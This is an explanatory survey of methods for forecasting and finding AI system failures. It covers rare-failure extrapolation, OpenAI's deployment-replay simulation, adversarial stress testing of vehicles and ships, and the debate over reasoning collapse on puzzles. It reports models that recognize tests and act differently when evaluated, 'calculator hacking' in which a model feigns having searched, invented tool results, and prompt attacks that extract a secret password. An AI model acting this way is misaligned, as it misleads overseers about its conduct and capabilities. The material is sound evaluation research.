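The forecasts also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because one model wrote both sets under the same instructions. In practice, attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and people find new uses for a more capable model.

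Even when the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, the forecast can fail if the small sample happens to lack a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts, and the forecast for the worst of 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

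Their analysis separates three sources of error. The first is random noise in the top scores, which tends to make a forecast based on ten points too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. The second is curvature in the true tail, which can make a straight-line forecast too high or too low. The third arises when the test misses a rare and risky kind of input. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs, and the forecast can be far too low.

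If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model so that its worst failures would fall closer to the forecast line. They told small models to keep a password secret and attacked them with prompts. About one in 300 of these prompts were of an especially effective kind. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of that kind, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. After training, the squared error of the forecast on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60, and the worst leaks became far less likely.

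A model trained this way could learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply, where the scoring doesn't detect it. The researchers checked for this in a model with four billion parameters, which leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 sampled replies before training and in none afterwards. They haven't tried the method on models with more than eight billion parameters.

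### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take the other approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They collect recent conversations between users and an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and language models grade them for known kinds. If 20 in 100,000 replies contain harassment, the forecast for the new model is the same rate. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

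The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to invented tool results, in about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and the researchers left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, the team fixed its predictions before any member had looked at the outcomes. The team registered a first set in March 2026, before the model came out, then improved the simulation and registered a revised set in April, after the release.

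The simulation usually predicted the direction of larger changes correctly. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts got 7 right (54%). Three of that test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it gave no direction because none of the models had failed on those prompts.

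The forecasts of actual rates were more mixed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The table shows selected rates for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
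| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse on the measure the team had chosen in advance. Many rates barely changed between the two models, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate for them. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But a developer can't use this to choose between the two forecasts, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change.

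The simulation's largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Yet calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the audit. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the researchers later simulated that model's release, so OpenAI could have known about it before users encountered it. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common behavior.

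### Where the simulation goes wrong

A simulated rate can be wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation runs the model under different conditions from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by simulating GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The ratio of the forecast to the actual rate then splits into two factors:

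forecast / actual = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / actual)

The first factor compares two simulations that differ only in their conversations. The second compares a simulation with reality on the same kind of conversations, which isolates the effect of the artificial conditions. One factor can partly cancel the other, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both are small.

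Most of the largest errors came from the artificial conditions. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software and the software OpenAI uses to serve ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. If they are right, better engineering could remove much of the error. They warn that these results don't cover a sudden change in what a model can do, which might change users' requests much more.

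Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. An agent may make hundreds of calls to outside systems, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. The researchers used another language model to imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to networks. They then had a model compare real and simulated runs in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Without the extra material, the model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the model did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

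Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could get a rough forecast of a model's behavior in chat this way, though nobody has shown that it works for agents.

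OpenAI has since used simulation in its regular safety reports. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, so that errors common to both would matter less. It forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When it simulated the predecessor on that model's own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. Repeated changes like this make it hard to build a track record, even if each one improves the method.

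### Prompts that don't look like tests

Another advantage of replay over handwritten tests is that models are less likely to treat it as a test. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of tests of whether models behave as their developers intend. It can also grow during training. In one run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the measured rate of awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one.

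Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own earlier work came from real use or from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The model's written reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called "solution.py", which real users' conversations usually lack. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or looking for help with schoolwork.

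A model may recognize a test when asked but not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about oversight or grading. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of two groups of tests for scheming and cheating. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. A comment in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors or unexpected file changes may still trigger such remarks. This seems to happen in both real and simulated use.

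These measurements come from GPT-5.2, and newer models mention tests more often. Transformer, a news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned them much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it writes down less of its reasoning. Forkast puts the rate at 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, based on tests by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator. Replayed conversations become more useful as models recognize conventional tests more often, provided the simulation has no telltale features of its own.

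### Rare failures and unforeseen ones

Replay is still plain sampling, so it can't detect very rare failures. For the release of GPT-5.4, the team calculated how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for an audit of about 700,000 real conversations to find it reliably. They assumed the audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times, and allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. The threshold was 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000 conversations. Misbehavior at that rate would occur about 20 times in the sample on average, with only about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times.

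Counting a known behavior is easier than discovering a new one, but OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. About 90% of the time, a simulation of a million conversations would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. Extrapolation might still forecast it if more ordinary queries show the same risk building up gradually. To extrapolate, testers have to decide in advance which failure to measure and estimate an elicitation probability for every query, which can take hundreds of answers per query, whereas replay takes one. Jones and colleagues suggest saving some of this effort by abandoning low-risk queries early, and Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probabilities with rare-event methods such as their own. Neither simulation nor extrapolation will give any warning of a failure that depends on an unusual kind of input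 missing from the sample.

Testers could combine the two strategies by extrapolating from replayed conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest a different extension, in which testers would replay more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correct for the bias, as in importance sampling. The test on toxic WildChat prompts gives some idea of how extrapolating from real messages might turn out, because those prompts came from real users. The forecasts in that test were too low for every model.

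## How do testers search for inputs on which a system breaks?

Plain sampling and replayed conversations reveal only the failures that happen to occur. A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next, so it can find failures that random tests would almost never produce. It doesn't measure how often those failures occur in use.

### Closing in on the boundary

The simplest search starts from a case the system handles and changes the case until the system fails. The tester chooses changes that bring the system closer to failure, as judged by a measure such as the smallest gap between two vehicles during a run. A boundary-seeking search looks for pairs of nearly identical inputs with different outcomes, called boundary pairs.

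Suppose a driverless car traveling at 20 meters per second toward a stationary obstacle takes 0.6 seconds to react and then slows by 8 meters per second every second. It covers 20 × 0.6 = 12 meters before braking and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 meters while braking, so it needs 37 meters to stop. A tester who doesn't know this figure tries 60 meters, where the car stops, and 30 meters, where it crashes. The tester then keeps trying the midpoint between the shortest distance at which the car stopped and the longest at which it crashed.

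| Distance to obstacle (meters) | Result |
|---|---|
| 60 | Stops with 23 meters to spare |
| 30 | Crashes |
| 45 | Stops with 8 meters to spare |
| 37.5 | Stops with 0.5 meters to spare |
| 33.75 | Crashes |
| 35.63 | Crashes |
| 36.56 | Crashes at about 2.6 meters per second |
| 37.03 | Stops with 3 centimeters to spare |

The last two runs are a boundary pair, less than half a meter apart. A tester could have avoided most of this work by using the measure of closeness. Moving the obstacle from 60 to 45 meters cut the spare distance from 23 meters to 8, so the runs at those two distances already suggested a boundary at 37 meters.

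To interpret a boundary, a tester needs to know what the car could physically have done. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses a braking function B(v), the distance a vehicle needs to stop safely from speed v. If B(20) is 37 meters, the crash at 36.56 meters shows only the limits of the brakes and the reaction time. A crash at 45 meters would show that the software braked too late.

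Halving the distance also assumes that a system that passes one case will pass every easier one, which isn't always true. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs at merges, lane changes and intersections. Five of them sometimes passed a hard case and then failed an easier one, for instance with the approaching car farther away. In those five, this happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of the test cases. For such a program, one boundary pair doesn't separate the safe cases from the unsafe ones.

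### Looking for the most probable failure

Something can go wrong at each of the many steps in a drive, such as a sensor misreading a distance or another driver swerving. In adaptive stress testing, a second program, the adversary, chooses these disturbances in a simulator and learns by trial and error which ones cause a failure.

An adversary with enough freedom will nearly always succeed. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. They therefore have the adversary look for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Write xₜ for the disturbance at step t, sₜ for the state of the simulation at that step, and F for the set of failure states. The objective is then to

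maximize P(x₀ | s₀) × P(x₁ | s₁) × … × P(xₙ | sₙ), subject to the run ending in F.

Suppose a crash could be caused either by one large sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 or by three smaller errors in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 20. The three smaller errors together have a probability of 1 in 8,000, so the adversary should prefer them.

Reinforcement learning trains a program to make choices that earn more reward, so this objective has to be expressed as a reward. At each step the adversary receives log P(xₜ | sₜ), which is close to zero for a likely disturbance and very negative for an unlikely one. If a run ends without a failure, the adversary receives a further penalty, which is larger the further it was from causing one. It can therefore learn from near misses before it has caused a crash.

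Lee and colleagues developed the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. They searched for the most likely near collisions between two or three aircraft and reported them to the development team. The simulator was too complicated to control in every detail. According to *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the adversary instead chose the seeds, the starting numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generators.

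They also built a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. Such failures are hard to dismiss as unavoidable, because the older system avoids them. They used this version to compare ACAS X with its predecessor, TCAS.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) applied a version of the method to ships. An adversary steered two ships near a third, which had a collision-avoidance system. The adversary could give each of its two ships up to five new waypoints, with a limit on how sharply they turned. It caused a collision with the third ship in 68 of 100 traffic situations.

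That figure is less alarming than it looks. The collision-avoidance system was deliberately simple, and the researchers knew that it could respond to only one ship at a time. They also don't report how often randomly chosen waypoints would have caused a collision. The adversary had partly learned the behavior of this one system, which always turned to starboard. When the researchers made the system turn to port, the number of collisions fell to 19. It rose to 55 only after they retrained the adversary on both versions. The 32 situations without a collision don't show that the system was safe either, because in some of them the other ships could not have reached it.

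### Looking for many different failures

Once an adversary finds one reliable way to cause a crash, it has little reason to look for others. Diffusion-based failure sampling aims to produce the full range of failures, each in proportion to its probability. Importance sampling would ideally draw failures in the same proportions.

A diffusion model is a neural network, best known for generating images, that turns random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps. Testers use one here to generate sequences of disturbances. They run a batch of sequences, keep those that came closest to failure, retrain the model on them and repeat. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports that this approach matched the true mix of failures more closely than other methods did on five test problems, with up to 1,200 numbers to choose per run. *Diffusion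 Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a driving scenario in which another method, the cross-entropy method, produced too few failures of two common kinds and too many of a rare kind that lay between them.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) tested both approaches on the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. The trucking company Torc Robotics supported the work, and some of its staff took part. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driving program crashed in 40.1% of ordinary random runs. The commercial software didn't crash in 2,000 such runs, so its failure rate under these errors could still be up to about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

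The researchers trained each search method for 1,000 runs and then tested it for 300.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Adaptive stress testing found collisions with far less computation, but they tended to follow one pattern and were much less probable. Taken at face value, the two log-probabilities imply that the probabilities differ by a factor of about 10^600. The totals stop at the moment of collision, so differences in run length may explain part of the gap. Even so, adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most probable failure, and it clearly didn't find it.

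The likely reason is the size of the penalty for runs without a crash. In a preliminary trial with a penalty of 1,000, 72% of the runs ended in a collision, with an average log-probability of −2,124. With a penalty of 10,000, the share rose to 96% and the average log-probability fell to −5,360. When the penalty is that large, the adversary scores better by crashing the truck than by missing, even if the crash requires very improbable events. Testers who want plausible failures therefore have to accept finding fewer of them.

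### Saving expensive tests

A simulated drive can take several minutes, and a test with a real machine takes much longer and may damage it. Testers can run fewer tests by starting from drives that almost went wrong. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, December 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that examines recordings of simulated drives without a collision. It projects the paths of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, ranks the riskiest moments and cuts a 6- or 10-second clip around each. It then reruns the clip with small changes, such as a different model of car or a different steering angle for the nearest vehicle.

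Across two driving programs, Foresee found about 129% more collisions than a search around random moments and 38% more than a search guided by SelfOracle, a tool that predicts failures from unusual camera images. Most of the advantage came from one program, InterFuser, where Foresee averaged 94 collisions and the search around random moments averaged 33. For the other, Transfuser, the averages were 28 and 21.

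The researchers also restarted InterFuser's drives at almost every second to see how many collisions they could find. That search took 66.5 hours and found about 233. Foresee found 40% as many in 6.4 hours. Foresee is therefore good for finding some failures quickly, but a tester who used only Foresee would have missed most of the collisions that the longer search found.

Another way to save tests is to try many cases on a cheap substitute, or proxy, and run only the most promising on the real system. The proxy may be a simulator or a simpler version of the system. Its failures don't always carry over, so Parashar, Luo and colleagues, in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (August 2026), correct for the mismatch. They train a model on the few real tests to predict how badly the system will do, then estimate the risk of a new case from similar ones:

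risk = average of (ŷ − βz) over n similar cases + average of βz over k further proxy runs

Here ŷ is the model's prediction, z is the proxy's result, and β reflects how closely the two are correlated. Suppose ŷ averages 0.5 and z averages 0.4 over the n cases, while z averages 0.6 over the further runs. The n cases were apparently easier than the cases around them. With β at 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the proxy is unrelated to the real system, β is zero and the proxy does not affect the estimate.

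The method also favors cases unlike those already tested. It found up to twice as many failures as competing methods with the same number of real tests. How much the proxy helps depends on how well it tracks the real system. When the researchers tested vehicle recognition in real street images, using synthetic copies as the proxy, the correlation was about 0.5, and the proxy raised the share of tests that revealed a failure from 17% to 24%. On a driving task with a correlation of about 0.15, it added little.

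### Failures that would never happen, or that nobody could prevent

A long list of crashes may show only that the other vehicles drove badly. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis that found other vehicles responsible for 151 of the 192 accidents produced by a search tool called AV-Fuzzer. In another experiment, where the other vehicles started at random positions and held a constant speed, they were responsible for all 1,109 accidents. Better methods don't remove the problem entirely. Four of the nine collisions that diffusion-based sampling found for the truck were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could.

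The usual remedy is a likelihood term, but it is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses. Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring a real sensor's errors, so their most likely failures are likely only for a sensor that barely meets the specification. Sitorus and colleagues generated ship routes using a score that favors smooth changes of course and a reward for heading toward a collision. The smooth changes make the routes look natural, but the score doesn't measure how often real ships sail them. Naziri and Stocco describe their changes to steering as slight, although their tool draws the angle at random from the simulator's whole range.

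Li and colleagues prefer to restrict the tests to scenes where the other vehicles have the right of way and obey the traffic rules, and where the tester has first calculated that the car has a safe option. A crash is then the car's fault, however rare the situation. The calculation is manageable only for short scenes with a single conflict, such as one merge.

Real accidents are another source of plausible cases. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started from 2,295 US crash reports involving automated vehicles and kept the 235 that had unredacted descriptions and movements their simulator could easily reproduce. A language model then rewrote the descriptions as test scenarios, replaced some crashes with plausible alternatives and adjusted the details to bring the vehicles closer together. The finished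 scenarios therefore have realistic elements but don't reconstruct real crashes.

### One fault counted many times

A search that has found a weakness can keep producing variations on it. Li and colleagues describe a tool that generated 330 driving scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the 52 were distinct. The other 48 differed from them only in objects that should not have affected the car's decisions.

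Rewarding variety reduces the duplication but also somewhat lowers the number of failures found, so that number alone is a poor basis for comparing methods. When Parashar and colleagues removed the parts of their method that encourage variety, the share of tests revealing a failure in the street images rose from 24% to 32%. But their measure of how widely the failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48, and the share of severe failures fell from 3% to 1%.

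Testers can also group failures after the search. Warner and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which reduces long sequences to a few shared patterns, to 300 runs from adaptive stress testing. They found three groups and reconstructed a typical sequence of errors for each. These sequences caused collisions again in every scenario the team tried, so an engineer can study three examples instead of 300.

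However, failures on similar inputs can have different causes. Li and colleagues report that some driving programs passed a test but failed it when the whole scene was rotated on the map, with every distance and speed unchanged. The number of groups is therefore only a rough guide to the number of faults, and engineers have to trace the causes to know how many repairs the system needs.

### Errors in the simulator

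A search for collisions will also find collisions caused by errors in the simulator. Naziri and Stocco found that CARLA, the simulator they used, could place invisible objects on the road, and that vehicles crashed into them at the start of a clip. They raised the starting positions slightly to keep these collisions from inflating their results.

The most direct check is physical replay, in which testers recreate the case with a real vehicle on a closed course. If the failure doesn't recur after several attempts, testers first suspect the simulator. Warner and colleagues didn't examine the gap between simulation and reality, so nobody knows how many of the truck's collisions would happen on a road.

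Parashar and colleagues came closer to such a check with a four-legged robot. They used about 2,000 simulated runs to guide 30 tests of the robot, and counted a failure only when the physical robot strayed too far from the commanded speed. About 20% of their tests revealed severe failures, while the main competing method found none. They repeated the experiment only twice, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Testers who replay only the cases that looked dangerous in simulation will also miss failures that don't appear in simulation, so they need to run some real tests of cases that looked safe.

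### Searching for failures in language models

The same kind of search works on language models, but small steps are harder to define because text changes a word at a time. The boundary can also be abrupt, since Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can greatly change a request's elicitation probability. Answers vary from run to run, so a boundary pair has to be two similar prompts with clearly different failure rates, and testers need to run each prompt many times to estimate those rates. To measure how close a prompt is to causing a failure, testers can use a grader's score or the probability that the model gives to a failing answer.

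A likelihood term is useful for studying accidents, because a prompt that nobody would write by chance causes few of them. It can mislead in studies of deliberate misuse, because attackers choose their prompts and an improbable one can become common once somebody publishes it. Testers therefore need to decide which risk they are studying before they discard strange inputs.

A search can easily produce duplicates, since 25 wordings of one request may all expose the same weakness. The grader can also mislead a search, as a faulty simulator can. A search that keeps the answers scored as most harmful will collect answers the grader has misjudged along with those that are really harmful. The equivalent of physical replay is to run the prompt repeatedly on the product people use and have a person read the answers.

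## How hard must a problem be before a model's reasoning breaks down?

To look for a limit in a model's reasoning, testers can take a puzzle, keep its rules fixed and raise one difficulty setting step by step. They run the model several times at each level, check every answer with a program, and plot the share of correct answers against the level. Exam questions are less suitable, because testers can't make them harder in small steps and a model may have seen them in training. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had seen problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, because people scored higher on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, but models scored lower.

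A common choice is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, the other N − 1 must all be on the spare peg, and afterwards they have to move again to land on top of it. If T(N) is the length of the shortest solution, then

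T(N) = 2 × T(N − 1) + 1

and so T(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

### Kinds of difficulty

A long solution can be easy to find. In the Tower of Hanoi, you can work out which disk to move at step n by writing n in binary and counting places from the right until the first 1. Step 12 is 1100 in binary, so the third-smallest disk moves. Someone who knows this simple rule and a similar one for the direction never has to plan ahead, however many disks there are.

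Branching is the number of options at each step. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With three pairs and a boat for two, the player can fill the boat in 21 ways for the first crossing, but only nine are safe. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings, but the player has to search for it.

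Computational complexity describes how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, even for a good method. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. Lawsen (2025) points out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the work of finding a nearly shortest plan grows only in proportion to the number of blocks. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case.

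Even within one puzzle, a larger version can be easier to solve than a smaller one. If the boat in River Crossing holds four, one pair can stay in it and ferry the others across, a pair at a time. A hundred pairs then take 197 crossings but almost no planning. The puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three is much smaller but far harder to solve.

### Apple's experiment

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published their study of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model derived from it, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned off, and DeepSeek-V3, R1's non-reasoning counterpart. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

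Each model tried four puzzles at several sizes, with 25 attempts at each size of each puzzle. A simulator checked every move, and a solution failed if it contained a single illegal move. Solutions didn't have to be the shortest possible.

| Puzzle | Difficulty setting | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks (N) | 2^N − 1 moves | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
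| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each color (N) | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each color (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actors and agents | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | About 30 blocks |

In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a single line must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color. The exact point of collapse varied between models. A score of zero in 25 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 11%, at 95% confidence.

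The researchers describe three regimes. On easy puzzles, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest puzzles, both kinds scored practically zero, even when the standard models got as many tokens in total as the reasoning models, spread over repeated attempts.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles became harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they were mostly far below their token limits. This decline was the most surprising result, and it was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

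Shojaee and colleagues also put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the models have trouble carrying out a procedure, because the method determines every move. The Checker Jumping test is weaker evidence, because its method was to try moves and back up from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

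### Which objections hold

Lawsen's comment appeared within days, and Claude Opus wrote most of it. According to The Decoder, it was never meant as a genuine rebuttal, but some of its arguments are sound. The first is that long answers run into output limits. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, which gives the following totals.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one complete move list |
|---|---|---|
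| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

Within the 64,000-token limit, no model could have written out a solution for 13 disks or more. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the cases with more than 12 disks. But the full solution for eight disks is short enough that a model could have written it ten times and stayed well within the limit.

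Lawsen accepts that the collapse came before the limit, and suggests that models cut their answers short because they predict that the full answer would be too long. Some models did write that they were stopping for this reason. But this can't be the main explanation, because a model that was only shortening its answer would get the opening moves right, and the first illegal move usually came early. It came at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

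The objection to River Crossing is entirely correct about the larger cases. Apple tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, and those puzzles have no solution. Every model was bound to fail them, so these results provide no evidence about reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues now use only cases with fewer than six pairs. They reply that their models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

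In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues repeated both tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They used only solvable versions of River Crossing and gave the model ten attempts at each. It had little difficulty when the boat held two, including the three-pair case that the models Apple tested had failed. With room for four, the model reliably solved the puzzle even with 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three. The failure at three pairs was therefore a weakness of particular models, and the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

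The Tower of Hanoi results were much closer to Apple's. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far, which kept each answer short. The Decoder reports that this worked reasonably well with up to seven disks and failed with eight or more. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

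This is further evidence that output length isn't the cause. But dividing the puzzle creates a new task, because a model that starts from a half-finished position has to work out where in the solution it is. Ten failures in ten attempts are also consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

In the re-test, tokens per request again dropped on the hardest puzzles, even though each request asked for only a few moves, so avoiding a long answer can't explain the drop. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think the model somehow detects that a puzzle is beyond it, but token counts can't establish this. In the experiment with two copies, the models kept using many tokens while they failed, so failure doesn't always come with less reasoning effort.

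Lawsen's third argument is that the models can produce a correct method for solving the puzzle. When he asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. He ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning.

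Both points are fair. The programs show that the models had a general solution to the Tower of Hanoi, whether worked out or remembered, but they don't refute the finding that the models failed to carry it out move by move. A supporter of Apple's conclusions conceded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

The argument over programs is partly about which system to test. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model alone when products such as ChatGPT can run code. Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand, although software could do it instantly. Whether a test should allow tools depends on whether it is meant to show users what a product can do or show researchers what the model does by itself.

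Blocks World had a smaller flaw. The prompt specified the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one, so a model that followed the instructions was attempting a harder problem than the one it was graded on.

### Random choices and accumulated errors

A model chooses tokens partly at random, so a long answer has many chances to include an unlucky one. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether this explained the failures by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. The model failed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and did not fail until nine. In Blocks World, it failed at four blocks without sampling but solved 44.1% of those puzzles with it. Random sampling therefore did not cause the failures, and it even helped a little.

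A model can make small errors even without random sampling. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) traces them to attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the relevant earlier tokens. In a long, repetitive task, many tokens look alike, and slight errors in attention can build up until the model writes a wrong token.

They tested this explanation on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they supplied the binary rule and scrambled the labels of ten disks so a memorized solution would be useless. They then asked for increasing numbers of moves, starting with the first few. Accuracy fell along the curve their theory predicts, and they conclude that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning.

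A good fit is limited evidence because the researchers adjust two numbers in the curve for each model and task. The curve also didn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition. A change to the prompt gives more direct support. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit in a multiplication with its place, it became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Labels make it easier to attend to the right digit but don't make the multiplication simpler.

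The answer format can also help to locate errors. In the tests in *LEAD* (2026), the model receives the best strategy and writes down both its next move and the resulting position. It has misapplied the strategy if it chooses the wrong move from a correct position, and has lost track of the puzzle if it chooses the right move but writes the wrong position.

### Nine puzzles and six models

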